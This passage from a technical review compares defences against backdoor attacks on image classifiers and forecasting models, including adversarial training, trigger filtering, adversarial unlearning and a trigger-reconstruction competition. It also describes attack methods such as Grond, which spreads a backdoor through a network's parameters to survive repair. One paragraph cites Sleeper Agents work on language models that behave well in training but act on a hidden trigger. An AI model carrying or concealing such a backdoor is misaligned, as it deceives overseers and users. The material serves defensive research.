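| Blended | Random noise, strength 0.2 | 79.38% | 12.53% |

Comparing rows with similar accuracy is fairer than comparing equal budgets, because a random perturbation does less damage than an adversarial one of the same size. At about 84% accuracy, the patch trigger succeeded 45% of the time with random perturbations and 3% of the time with adversarial ones. The difference for the blended trigger was similar. Random perturbations weakened both backdoors when they were strong enough, but they reduced accuracy more and gave less protection than adversarial ones.

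The journal version repeated the noise test, this time randomly adding or subtracting the full budget at every pixel. At about 87% accuracy, the backdoor attack succeeded 30.96% of the time after training with random changes of 16/255, but less than 5% of the time with adversarial changes of 4/255. Perturbations that were nine parts adversarial and one part random raised accuracy by one or two percentage points and hardly weakened the protection. When only six parts in ten were adversarial, most of the protection disappeared.

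### Guarding against patches and whole-image triggers together

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose between per-pixel and spatial training. Gao and colleagues therefore combined them in composite adversarial training, which works as follows for each training image:

1. It searches for the spatial distortion that increases the loss most.
2. It searches for the most harmful per-pixel change to the distorted image.
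3. It updates the network on the result, using the recorded label.

Their first version used small budgets, 2/255 per pixel and 0.025 for the distortion. They tested it on seven cases of the same four attacks, including three variants of the BadNets patch and two blended patterns. BadNets was now dirty-label, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the images with patches. On CIFAR-10, the attacks' average success rate across the seven cases fell from 97.24% to 2.44%, and the highest single rate was 5.48%. Accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%.

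Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 75.89% to 56.18%. The attacks' average success rate fell to 5.46%, but one of the blended patterns still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also compared composite training with methods that repair a trained network or isolate suspicious images during training. The best of these on CIFAR-10 was neural attention distillation, a repair method, with an average attack success rate of 7.77% and an accuracy of 88.20%. A defender who cares more about accuracy would prefer it to composite training, although it needs some clean data and composite training doesn't.

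Both kinds of perturbation were necessary. Spatial training alone reduced the blended attack's success rate only to about 80%, and per-pixel training alone was ineffective against BadNets. Gao and colleagues also tried combining per-pixel perturbations with ones limited by how much they change a neural network's internal representation of the image, but this still failed against both patch attacks.

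The tests are biased towards the composite method because Gao and colleagues chose its two components after seeing which attacks each one defeated, then tested it on much the same attacks. The journal version included two more attacks. One of them, which adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image, still succeeded more than 10% of the time after composite training. Per-pixel training alone had defeated this attack at a budget of 12/255, but the composite method's per-pixel budget was only 4/255. Composite training also left part of the BadNets backdoor in place when the attacker poisoned 5% or 10% of the images.

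### An attacker who expects the defence

An attacker who knows that the developer will use adversarial training can design the poison accordingly. Gao and colleagues simulated this with two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, the developer adversarially trains a network on the poisoned images. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses small changes to those images so that the trained network assigns images with the trigger to the target class.

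Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every adjustment to the poison. The attack instead approximated the solution by choosing changes that made the network's gradients resemble those the attacker's goal would produce. It adjusted the poison 250 times, adversarially retraining the stand-in network along the way, and poisoned 1% of the images.

| Largest change to a poisoned image | Success rate, normal training | Success rate, adversarial training (8/255) |
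|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 1.66% | 2.79% |
| 8/255 | 25.10% | 2.67% |
| 16/255 | 48.68% | 2.49% |

The attack never succeeded against adversarial training, but it didn't work very well against normal training either. Gao and colleagues attribute its failure to the difficulty of the optimisation, so a better solver might do more damage. They also tested it only against per-pixel training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the defence would withstand an informed attacker, and it provides no evidence about the composite method.

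### Removing the most stubborn examples first

*Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) starts from the same difference between patches and whole-image triggers. Its method, A-ABL, removes the examples that adversarial training handles badly and then trains adversarially on the rest, rather than trying to cover both kinds of trigger with perturbations.

It relies on how a backdoored network responds to perturbed training images. A small perturbation easily changes its prediction for most clean images. When an image contains a strong patch, the link between the patch and the target class is so firm that the same perturbation usually leaves the prediction unchanged. A-ABL therefore has three stages:

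1. Train a network normally on all the data for 20 passes, so that it learns the backdoor if there is one.
2. Perturb every training image with BIM, using five steps and a budget of 2/255 for the small images, and remove those whose predictions the perturbation fails to change.
3. Train a new network on the remaining images with PGD perturbations of up to 8/255.

In practice, the second stage uses a loss threshold instead of checking whether each prediction flips. The loss penalises misclassified examples heavily, so the training images tend to split into a low-loss group and a high-loss group. An algorithm picks the threshold that best separates the groups, and A-ABL discards the images below it.

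Some other filters look for images that the network learns unusually quickly. Zhao and Wressnegger found that this worked against BadNets when 10% of the images were poisoned, but at 1% the poisoned images stood out only under perturbation.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. The attacker initially poisoned 10% of the data, or half of the target class in the clean-label case.

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoned share after filtering | Success rate, adversarial training alone | Success rate, A-ABL |
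|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 0.13% | 100% | 1.26% |
| Trojan | Fixed patch | 0.06% | 100% | 1.44% |
| Label-consistent | Fixed patch, clean labels | 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.59% |
| IAB | Stripes that depend on the image | 0.32% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Blended | Fixed, whole image | 10.04% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| SSBA | Whole image, different for each image | 10.49% | 7.57% | 4.94% |
| WaNet | Whole image, bent | 11.52% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

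In the column for adversarial training alone, a per-pixel budget of 8/255 again removes whole-image triggers and leaves patches fully effective. The attacks here mostly used dirty labels, and much more poison than Gao and colleagues used. IAB and SSBA both compute a new trigger for every image, but adversarial training alone defeated only SSBA. Depending on the input, as BackTime's trigger does, therefore doesn't necessarily make a trigger fragile. Zhao and Wressnegger consider the trigger's visibility more important.

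The filter and adversarial training complement each other. The filter removed almost all images with patches but few of those with faint triggers. After normal training on the filtered data, the blended attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. IAB is an intermediate case. The filter left only 0.32% poisoned images, but these were enough for a 99.93% success rate after normal training. Adversarial training reduced this rate to 6.88%, although it had failed against the same trigger when 10% of the images were poisoned. The share of poisoned data matters similarly in the two-input example.

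A-ABL was only slightly less accurate than adversarial training alone, averaging 82.90% on CIFAR-10 compared with 83.42%. It also worked on other datasets, where attacks succeeded on average 1.29% of the time on a set of traffic signs and 1.83% on Tiny-ImageNet. But its filter removes many clean examples. On the traffic signs, it discarded about half of the training images when there was no attack, which lowered accuracy from 89.27% to 87.43%.

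The method was least successful against WaNet when 20% of the images were poisoned. WaNet adds two distorted decoy images for each poisoned one, so the attacker altered 60% of the data. The attack's success rate was 14.28%, and the model's accuracy fell to 72.17%.

Zhao and Wressnegger did not test an attacker who knows about the filter. Such an attacker could look for a trigger that is weak enough to pass the filter's budget of 2/255 but strong enough to survive training at 8/255. The seven triggers were not designed to have both properties, and none did.

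### When the attacker runs the training

All of these defences assume that the developer trains the network. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead consider an attacker who supplies a finished network, a situation similar to BadTime's. Their attack, Grond, uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger. The attacker trains a stand-in network on clean data and computes a single pattern, usually no larger than 8/255 per pixel, that pushes many images towards the target class. The attacker then adds the pattern to some training images of that class without changing their labels.

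Such a trigger already contains features of the target class, so the network doesn't have to change much to respond to it. The attacker also hides the backdoor in the parameters. After each pass through the data, the attacker estimates an upper limit on how strongly each internal channel can react to its input. If a channel's limit is unusually high, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's average. Repeating this spreads the backdoor over many channels, so a defender can't remove it by deleting a few prominent ones.

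On CIFAR-10, the Grond attack had a success rate of 98.04% before any defence, and the backdoored model had an accuracy of 93.43%. Xu and colleagues tested Grond against many repair methods, including I-BAU, which trains a finished network further with a min-max procedure similar to adversarial training. After I-BAU, Grond's success rate was still 93.92%. The success rate of AdvDoor, an attack with the same trigger and target class but without Grond's treatment of the weights, fell from 100% to 16.99%.

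A network that was stable against all changes of up to 8/255 could not respond to a trigger of this size, so the repaired network evidently wasn't stable, even though the repair resembles adversarial training. The attack was less consistent on other architectures. On VGG16, I-BAU reduced the success rate to 14.53% when the attacker had computed the trigger on a different type of network, but only to 76.51% when the attacker had used the same type. On DenseNet121, the corresponding rates were 48.14% and 54.76%.

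The result limits what a defender can conclude from the older experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Zhao and Wressnegger. They showed that adversarial training can stop a network from learning certain backdoors, but removing a backdoor that an attacker has carefully spread through a finished network is a different task, even when the trigger is small enough to fit inside the perturbation set.

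### What could hold for forecasters

The success rate changes sharply partly because classes are discrete. A classifier's output switches when the evidence for one class overtakes that for another, so a gradual weakening of the trigger can cause a sudden drop, like the one between budgets of 12/255 and 16/255. A forecast changes continuously, so halving a forecaster's response to the trigger would leave a false traffic jam half as large, which might still be enough to disrupt the traffic lights.

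The advantage of adversarial over random perturbations doesn't depend on classes, so it probably carries over to forecasting models. Heinrich and colleagues found a similar difference in their wind power experiments, though without a backdoor.

The trigger's size and shape should also matter in forecasting, because they are properties of the input. BadTime's trigger resembles a patch because it can change a few readings by a large amount. BackTime's trigger makes small changes, like the blended trigger, but to only about a tenth of the readings, so the image results don't clearly show how adversarial training would affect it.

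Spatial adversarial training is harder to transfer to forecasting. Moving the pixels in a picture of a cat slightly leaves its label correct, but moving readings in time can change the correct forecast. If a rise in traffic arrives ten minutes later, the peak that follows it probably does too, and training on the original future values would teach the forecaster the wrong timing. A developer training on time warps would have to keep them very small or adjust the future values as well.

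A-ABL's flipped predictions have no direct counterpart in forecasting, but its loss threshold does. A developer could discard the windows whose forecast error stays lowest under perturbation. However, an empty road at night is easy to forecast with or without perturbations, so this filter might remove most of the quiet periods. There may also be no natural threshold, because forecast errors may not form two distinct groups.

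The strengthening that Weng and colleagues found seems to depend more on correct labels than on classes. A small forecasting example with invented numbers can reproduce it. Half of the training windows precede a drop of size 1, and the others precede no change. A genuine warning of size 0.5 appears before every drop. The attacker adds a trigger of size 2 to half of the windows that precede a drop and leaves all the recorded futures unchanged.

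The forecaster adds up its responses to the two inputs. Let $a$ be the drop it predicts from the warning alone and $b$ the drop it predicts from the trigger alone. The weights are then $a/0.5$ and $b/2$, and their sum is $W = 2a + b/2$ when neither is negative. If each input can change by up to $\varepsilon$, adversarial training minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2W^2 + \tfrac14\big(|1-a|+\varepsilon W\big)^2 + \tfrac14\big(|1-a-b|+\varepsilon W\big)^2.$$

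The terms belong to the windows without a drop, the drops without a trigger and the drops with one.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Response to the genuine warning, $a$ | Response to the trigger, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (normal training) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With normal training, the forecaster doesn't use the trigger, because the warning already predicts every drop. But the trigger is four times as large as the warning, so it produces the same response with a quarter of the weight. As the budget grows, the penalty on weights makes the forecaster rely on the trigger instead of the warning. The backdoor disappears only at a budget large enough to erase the genuine warning too. Gao and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in the success rate of their clean-label patch.

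The published attacks on forecasters put false future values in the training data, so their triggers already work after normal training and adversarial training can strengthen them less. An attacker who added the trigger only to records of real slumps would have to wait for slumps to occur, but the poisoned records would contain no false values for a defender to find.

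## Searching for the trigger and training against it

One trigger usually works on many inputs, so a defender who receives a finished model can search for a single perturbation that shifts the model's output across a set of clean inputs. The defender treats this perturbation as a stand-in for the trigger and trains the model further until it has no effect. This approach, called adversarial unlearning, comes from image classification. It can only work if the search finds the real trigger or something close to it, and the European Space Agency's competition tested how well people can find triggers in forecasting models.

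### One perturbation for all inputs

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, introduced I-BAU, the repair method that the Grond attack later withstood. The defender has a poisoned classifier and $n$ clean, correctly labelled images, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le C} H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

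Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the maximum is outside the sum, so the search looks for a single $\delta$ that raises the total loss across all the images. This loss is measured against the correct labels because the defender doesn't know the attacker's target class.

Zeng and colleagues first tried the obvious approach of alternating between computing a universal perturbation with an existing algorithm and training on it. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. They explain that the existing algorithm adds up perturbations computed for individual images, which can cancel each other out, and that the usual parameter update is justified only if the search has found the worst perturbation, which it rarely does.

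I-BAU therefore takes into account that the perturbation depends on the parameters. Each round has three steps:

1. Start with $\delta=0$ and move it by gradient steps to raise the average loss on the clean images, keeping its size below $C$.
2. Estimate how this $\delta$ would change if the parameters changed slightly.
3. Update the parameters using the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta H + \Big(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H, \qquad \frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\theta}\approx-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H.$$

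The first term is the ordinary update with $\delta$ held fixed, and the second corrects for how $\delta$ changes with $\theta$. If the search had reached a point where no small change to $\delta$ affects the loss, $\nabla_\delta H$ would be zero and the correction would vanish, so it matters only when the search stops early. The formula for $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ is then approximate, but Zeng and colleagues argue that methods of this kind work well despite such errors.

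I-BAU was tested against seven triggers on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the training images poisoned and 5,000 clean images for the repair. It reduced the attack success rates from at least 98% to between 3.42% and 18.30%; guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points. These figures were taken when I-BAU had lost about as much accuracy as the best competing defence, a point that a real defender couldn't identify. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still reduced one trigger's success rate from 99.96% to 4.00%, but accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

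The limit $C$ was 10 for images with 3,072 values between 0 and 1. A change of that size, spread evenly, alters each value by about 46/255, far more than the 8/255 common in adversarial training. On a set of traffic signs, I-BAU worked when the limit exceeded the trigger's own size, and raising it further hardly affected accuracy. A large limit probably does little harm because the model has to resist only one pattern at a time, rather than the worst change to each image. This would help against large triggers like BadTime's if it carried over to forecasting.

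### Perturbations that fool both models

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that I-BAU's search assumes the same trigger for every input. Their method, SAU, computes a separate perturbation for each image, but searches only for perturbations that could plausibly be the trigger.

The defender keeps an untouched copy of the poisoned model, with parameters $\theta_0$, and repairs a second copy, with parameters $\theta$. If the trigger still works after the repair, both models must assign a triggered image to the same wrong class, so the defender can rule out any perturbation that doesn't cause this shared mistake. Wei and colleagues prove that the backdoor's success rate is at most a risk based mainly on these shared mistakes, and that this risk is at most the ordinary adversarial risk. Like the stability argument, the proof requires the trigger to lie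 inside the perturbation set.

For each clean image, PGD looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$\lambda\cdot\tfrac12\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)+\mathcal{L}(f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta),y)\big]-\mathrm{JS}\big(p_\theta(x+\delta),\,p_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)\big).$$

The bracketed expression rewards fooling both models. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart their class probabilities are, so subtracting it rewards agreement between the models. Wei and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, ran five search steps and let each pixel value change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

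The repaired model then takes a gradient step to reduce

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[\tilde y\ne y]\,\log\big(1-p_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)\big),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the class that the untouched model assigns to the perturbed image. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second applies only when $\tilde y$ is wrong, and makes the repaired model less likely to choose that class too. It doesn't require the repaired model to get the perturbed image right.

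The table shows attack success rates from Wei and colleagues' tests, in which 10% of the training images were poisoned and the clean data amounted to 5% of the training set.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: no defence | I-BAU | SAU | Tiny ImageNet: no defence | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 95.03% | 1.21% | 1.53% | 100% | 98.31% | 0.53% |
| Blended (whole image) | 99.92% | 13.99% | 6.14% | 99.71% | 92.96% | 0.06% |
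| IAB (depends on the image) | 98.26% | 63.36% | 1.27% | 98.85% | 56.12% | 0.33% |
| Low-frequency (smooth pattern) | 99.28% | 21.83% | 4.18% | 98.57% | 88.04% | 0.97% |

The IAB results on CIFAR-10 support Wei and colleagues' objection, but Zeng and colleagues had reported that I-BAU reduced the same attack's success rate from 99.20% to 9.58%. Both groups used the same type of network but different amounts of clean data and some different settings, and it's unclear which difference matters. On Tiny ImageNet, I-BAU also did poorly against fixed triggers, so triggers that depend on the input can't fully explain its poor results there. Wei and colleagues' settings for I-BAU may not have suited those images.

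SAU failed on Tiny ImageNet against WaNet, which warps images. The largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.348, well above the limit of 0.2. SAU worked on CIFAR-10, where the average was 0.172. But SAU also removed the white BadNets patch, which can change a dark pixel by nearly 1, so a trigger that exceeds the limit doesn't always survive.

Wei and colleagues also compared SAU with plain adversarial training of the finished model, using the same clean data and perturbation limit. Against the blended trigger on Tiny ImageNet, plain adversarial training left an attack success rate of 38.03% and an accuracy of 46.39%. With SAU, the success rate was 0.02% and accuracy was 51.47%. Combining SAU's search with the plain update left a success rate of 1.77%, but accuracy fell to 38.35%. Combining the plain search with SAU's update left a success rate of 69.22%. SAU's search therefore contributes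 most to removing the backdoor, while its more lenient update preserves accuracy.

### Replacing the class labels

All the forecasting adaptations described here are untested. I-BAU's formula requires a correct output $y$, but this need not be a class, so $y$ can be the observed future values and $\mathcal{L}$ a forecast error. Squared error is a better choice than mean absolute error because the correction term uses second derivatives. In piecewise linear networks, which are common, the second derivatives of mean absolute error are zero almost everywhere, a problem that squared error avoids.

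The search could also find a legitimate change instead of the trigger, because a forecaster should respond to many changes that affect all windows alike. If every reading rises by 20 vehicles, the forecast should normally rise too, but a search for the most harmful universal perturbation may find this shift. Training on the shifted inputs with the original futures would then teach the model to ignore real changes in level. A developer could restrict the search to short patterns in a few channels, but this might exclude the trigger.

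SAU uses classes in two places. The search requires both models to make the same mistake, which in forecasting could mean that the perturbation moves both forecasts in the same way. With $d_\theta=f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_\theta(x)$ for the movement of the repaired model's forecast and $d_{\theta_0}$ for the untouched model's, the defender could maximise

$$\|d_\theta\|+\|d_{\theta_0}\|-\mu\,\|d_\theta-d_{\theta_0}\|,$$

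where $\mu$ sets the weight on agreement.

The update is harder to replace. A classifier can move away from one wrong class and settle on any other, but training a forecaster only to differ from a false forecast could produce another false forecast. The simplest substitute is the plain update, which trains the perturbed window towards its real future. SAU lost 13 points of accuracy on the blended trigger with that update, so a forecasting version might also lose accuracy.

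If the defender has a trusted older model $f_c$, the training target could instead be $f_c(x+\delta)$, its forecast from the same perturbed history. This would preserve legitimate responses to a change in level. The defender might still want to repair the newer model rather than go back to the older one, because the newer model has learned from more recent data.

### The Trojan Horse Hunt

The competition modelled this last situation. Spacecraft operators regularly retrain their forecasters as conditions change, and an attacker can falsify telemetry in transit or on a server before an update. Kotowski and colleagues therefore trained a clean forecaster first, then fine-tuned copies of it on poisoned telemetry. The forecaster was N-HiTS, a network with about 12.7 million parameters, which the agency is considering for operational use. It takes 400 ten-minute steps of three channels and predicts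 the next 400.

Each trigger lasts 75 steps, or 12.5 hours, in up to three channels. The attacker adds it to the readings instead of overwriting them, and the poisoned model $f_p$ adds a copy to its forecast:

$$f_p(X+T)\approx f_c(X)+T.$$

The poisoned part of the fine-tuning data was a thirtieth of the original telemetry. Kotowski and colleagues discarded triggers that the model didn't learn properly, so they tested reconstruction only on backdoors that worked. One of the 45 models, number 37, is a control with no backdoor, which leaves 44 triggers.

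Participants had the clean model and clean telemetry. They also knew the trigger's length and that the model would repeat the trigger, but not its shape, the delay before the copy or how the organisers had planted it. A real auditor would rarely know this much. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, explain that reconstructing the trigger would let experts judge whether a pattern is an attack or the desired response to a new sequence of commands. Inspecting the pattern before training against it can keep a defender from erasing a useful response. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't allow this check.

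The score for a reconstruction $\hat T$ is its average error over all 225 trigger values, as a share of the trigger's range:

$$\frac{1}{225}\sum_{i=1}^{225}\min\!\left(\frac{|T_i-\hat T_i|}{R},\,1\right), \qquad R=\max(T,0)-\min(T,0).$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 0. The zeros in $R$ were added later. The original formula used the difference between the trigger's highest and lowest values, which is zero for a constant trigger such as number 12.

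Participants could see their scores on 15 models during the competition, but the ranking was based on their scores on the other 30. Many triggers affect only one channel, so even a blank answer matches most of their values and scores fairly well.

| Entry | Score | Running time for all 45 models |
|---|---|---|
| Blank answer | 0.173 | None |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 42 minutes |
| Popular public notebook | 0.098 | 7 hours 9 minutes |
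| Third place, Shotte | 0.057 | Not published |
| Second place, ESA Sports | 0.051 | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| First place, AmbrosM | 0.044 | 13 hours 7 minutes |

Of the 217 teams, half did better than the blank answer and about a third beat the baseline. The winner's error was a quarter of the blank answer's. The baseline adapts Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign images to a given class. The adapted version favours patterns that change the forecast a lot and reappear in it.

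AmbrosM began with 35 simple shapes, such as steps and oscillations, kept the most promising and refined it with small adjustments and gradient descent. With $G(\delta)=f_p(X+\delta)-f_p(X)$ for the change that a candidate causes in the forecast, the search minimised

$$-\frac{\|G(\delta)\|}{\|G(\delta)-\delta\|^{1.3}+0.0001}.$$

This favours candidates that have a strong effect and reappear accurately. AmbrosM also repeatedly replaced the candidate $\delta$ with $G(\delta)$, since the real trigger should satisfy $G(T)=T$. ESA Sports evolved a population of 100 candidates and refined the best by gradient descent. Both teams tried candidates at several positions in the history, which improved accuracy considerably. They also set channels with only a weak pattern to zero.

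Much of this relies on the model reproducing its trigger in its forecast. BackTime's forecasters respond to a fluctuation in the input by forecasting a cone shape, so $G(T)$ would not equal $T$. A defender would have to look for any unusually large and consistent response, which narrows the search much less.

### Which triggers the teams missed

Some team reconstructed each of triggers 8, 11, 12 and 28 perfectly, to five decimal places. Others caused trouble even for the top three.

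| Trigger | Shape | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Random, rapid oscillation | ESA Sports' smoothing filter distorted it |
| 20 | Wave that swells and fades | All three teams placed it slightly off centre |
| 22, 29, 30 | Smooth S-shaped steps | Shotte returned triangles |
| 25 | Pattern in one channel | Shotte missed it completely |
| 31 | Large square wave in two channels | ESA Sports rounded it into a sine wave, and Shotte made it far too small |

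Trigger 31 was the hardest to reconstruct. The best reconstruction by any team scored 0.043, whereas the best scores for most other triggers were below 0.02. Smoothing meant to remove noise spoiled trigger 19, and a defender who expects smooth patterns could make the same mistake.

On the control model, 170 teams correctly reported no trigger. ESA Sports did so by entering zeros by hand after its search repeatedly failed to settle, so the result doesn't show that the methods recognise clean models automatically.

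Trigger 20 was difficult partly because the poisoned model also reacts to slightly shifted copies of the trigger, so the search has several nearly equal solutions. This worsens the score but could help a defender, because training needs a pattern that activates the backdoor, and a shifted copy can do that.

### Training on an imperfect copy

Kotowski and colleagues scored the reconstructions but didn't use them to repair the models. A linear example gives some idea of how accurate a reconstruction has to be. Suppose the backdoor adds a copy of $T$ to the forecast, scaled by how closely the change in the input matches $T$. Fine-tuning then makes the smallest change to the weights that cancels the response to $\hat T$. The share of the response to the real trigger that remains is

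$$1-\frac{(T\cdot\hat T)^2}{\|T\|^2\,\|\hat T\|^2}.$$

| Reconstruction | Response to the real trigger that remains |
|---|---|
| Correct shape, half the size | 0% |
| Sine wave instead of a square wave | 19% |
| One of two equally strong channels missing | 50% |
| Sine wave shifted by a quarter of its period | 100% |

The competition score doesn't measure how much of the backdoor is removed by training against a reconstructed trigger. If the true trigger is a square wave in one channel, a half-size copy would score 0.083 and a full-size sine wave 0.061. Lower is better, so the sine wave would get the better score although it removes less of the backdoor. The average score also hides complete misses. The popular notebook failed to reconstruct four triggers at all, and fine-tuning on those blank reconstructions would leave the backdoors intact.

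A half-size copy of the trigger may be useless in a nonlinear forecaster. If the model responds only above a certain size, the copy doesn't activate the backdoor and fine-tuning has nothing to correct. Shotte's undersized version of trigger 31 might work well in a linear forecaster but fail in a nonlinear one. The defender should therefore check that a reconstructed trigger produces a false forecast before training on it.

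Repeating the search can correct some of these errors. In the linear example, a search after the first round of fine-tuning could find the part of the trigger that the first reconstruction missed. I-BAU searches again after every update for this reason. But a low response from the model to the latest pattern doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, because the search may no longer be finding the trigger.

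Two studies from 2024 tested adversarial training against backdoors in language models, but not in forecasters. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* that training without the real trigger could leave a backdoor in place and teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The models then behaved well on the prompts used in training but not when the real trigger appeared. Later that year, Sheshadri and colleagues reported in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that perturbing a model's internal activations during training helped to remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

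### When no single pattern is the trigger

The competition's triggers suit a universal search because the attacker adds the same numbers to every input. BadTime instead overwrites the readings $x$ with fixed values $g$, so the change $g-x$ differs from window to window. A defender can search for the overwriting values $g$ instead of a change to add.

That doesn't solve the problem for BackTime, whose generator computes $g$ from the preceding readings. Suppose it produces an upward fluctuation when traffic is rising and a downward one when traffic is falling, and the model responds only when the fluctuation matches the trend. A fixed upward fluctuation then activates the backdoor only in windows where traffic is rising, and training against it leaves the response to the downward one intact. Another round of searching might find the second pattern, but a generator that adapts continuously to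 the readings can produce too many patterns to find one by one.

Searching separately for each window, as in SAU, removes this restriction. But it can also find far more ordinary adversarial perturbations that have nothing to do with the backdoor, and SAU's comparison between the two models excludes only some of them. A defender could instead train a generator to imitate the attacker's, and so search for a rule rather than a pattern. This too is untested, and the defender would have to guess which readings the attacker's generator uses.

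Kotowski and colleagues recommend that future competitions include triggers from BackTime and BadTime, several triggers per model and varying delays. They also warn that the winning searches would scale poorly to triggers of unknown length. Trigger synthesis did poorly when Nguyen and colleagues tested it on forecasters.

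## How adversarial training should be scored, and what other defences achieve

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of adversarial training against a backdoored forecaster. A similar test could exist in work on backdoored regression models outside time series, which also have continuous outputs. The attack papers offer only indirect evidence. Lin and colleagues used anomaly detectors to check how noticeable BackTime's changes to the data are, but that doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. Xiang and colleagues tried several defences against BadTime and report that, of these, only fine-tuning on half the training data removed the backdoor almost entirely.

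Nguyen and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on defending forecasting models. They adapted thirteen defences, and although adversarial training was not one of them, their results are a baseline it would have to beat. They also developed their own defence, TimeGuard, and a way of scoring defences that accounts for lost accuracy.

### Thirteen defences adapted to forecasting

Nguyen and colleagues trained FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM, a lightweight wavelet-based forecaster, on each of three data sets. These were PEMS03 traffic data from 358 sensors, weather data with 21 channels, and electricity transformer data with seven. They chose representative defences that were practical to adapt, and left out those that need a fixed list of classes. Adversarial training would have been practical to adapt, since it needs only a loss function.

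Ten of the thirteen defences act before, during or after training. The table shows how well these ten and TimeGuard defended against BackTime on the traffic data, with results averaged over the three forecasters. A higher triggered error means a weaker backdoor.

| Defence | Method | Needs extra clean data | Clean error | Triggered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 17.6 | 14.2 |
| Spectral | Removes windows with unusual internal representations | No | 18.7 | 15.2 |
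| TED | Removes windows whose nearest neighbours change unusually between layers | Yes | 18.6 | 14.0 |
| TED++ | Refines TED | Yes | 18.6 | 14.5 |
| ABL | Finds windows the model learns suspiciously easily and unlearns them | No | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| ESTI | Splits windows by training loss and isolates the suspicious ones | Yes | 19.2 | 15.9 |
| PDB | Plants a second, harmless backdoor | Yes | 19.0 | 22.4 |
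| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model further on clean windows | Yes | 18.9 | 18.2 |
| Fine-pruning | Removes units that clean inputs rarely activate, then fine-tunes | Yes | 18.7 | 19.7 |
| Neural attention distillation | Fine-tunes a copy, then trains the model to imitate it | Yes | 18.6 | 18.2 |
| IMS | Learns a mask over the network with the help of bounded perturbations | Yes | 18.4 | 14.4 |
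| TimeGuard | Trains each channel only on windows that look reliable | No | 18.0 | 39.3 |

Apart from TimeGuard, only four methods made much difference, and all four need clean data. Plain fine-tuning on 5% of the windows raised the triggered error by four points. Ordinary further training had no effect in the two-input example, but the trigger had its own input there, which it doesn't in real data. A study of adversarial fine-tuning would therefore need to include ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean windows for comparison. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of the extra training for an effect of the perturbations.

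The averages combine very different results from individual forecasters. Fine-tuning raised the triggered error from 10.8 to 17.8 on FEDformer and from 9.1 to 13.3 on SimpleTM, but only from 22.7 to 23.5 on TimesNet, where the attack was already weak.

PDB, the strongest of the existing methods, has the developer plant a second backdoor to counter the attacker's. During training, the developer adds a pattern of their choice to some inputs and shifts the targets for those inputs by a small fixed amount. Once the model is in use, the developer adds the same pattern to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. This is meant to make the developer's trigger override the attacker's. In the forecasting version, the developer had to know how long the attacker's trigger was. Nguyen and colleagues call this unrealistic and note that PDB does substantially worse without that knowledge.

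The other three defences, STRIP, TeCo and IBD-PSC, try to detect triggered inputs rather than repair the model. They disturb the input or the model and check whether the forecast changes unusually. The best of them, TeCo, had an average detection score (AUROC) of 0.551, where guessing gives 0.5. They are also slow. On the traffic data, STRIP increased the time for 200 forecasts from 2.5 seconds to 278 seconds.

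IMS also searches for bounded perturbations, which makes it the defence in the table most similar to adversarial training. Its failure is only weak evidence about adversarial training, which uses perturbations to retrain all of the parameters, because in several cases the IMS mask seems to have changed almost nothing. With FEDformer and a random trigger, for instance, the clean error was 16.286 both before and after IMS, and the triggered error moved only from 14.959 to 14.953.

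### Why most of them failed

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is signal dilution, which happens because the attacker poisons only some of the channels. BackTime alters about 107 of the 358 traffic sensors, so a filter that judges whole windows gets most of its information from the 251 clean sensors. Similarly, when a search for the trigger runs over all channels at once, the attacked channels contribute only part of the gradient, and the result is a smeared pattern.

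An experiment with TimeGuard supports this explanation. When Nguyen and colleagues made it evaluate whole windows instead of single channels, its triggered error fell from 39.3 to 14.9, little better than no defence. It is less certain that dilution defeated the older filters. If it did, they should work better when the attacker poisons every channel, but Nguyen and colleagues tested only PDB and TimeGuard in that setting.

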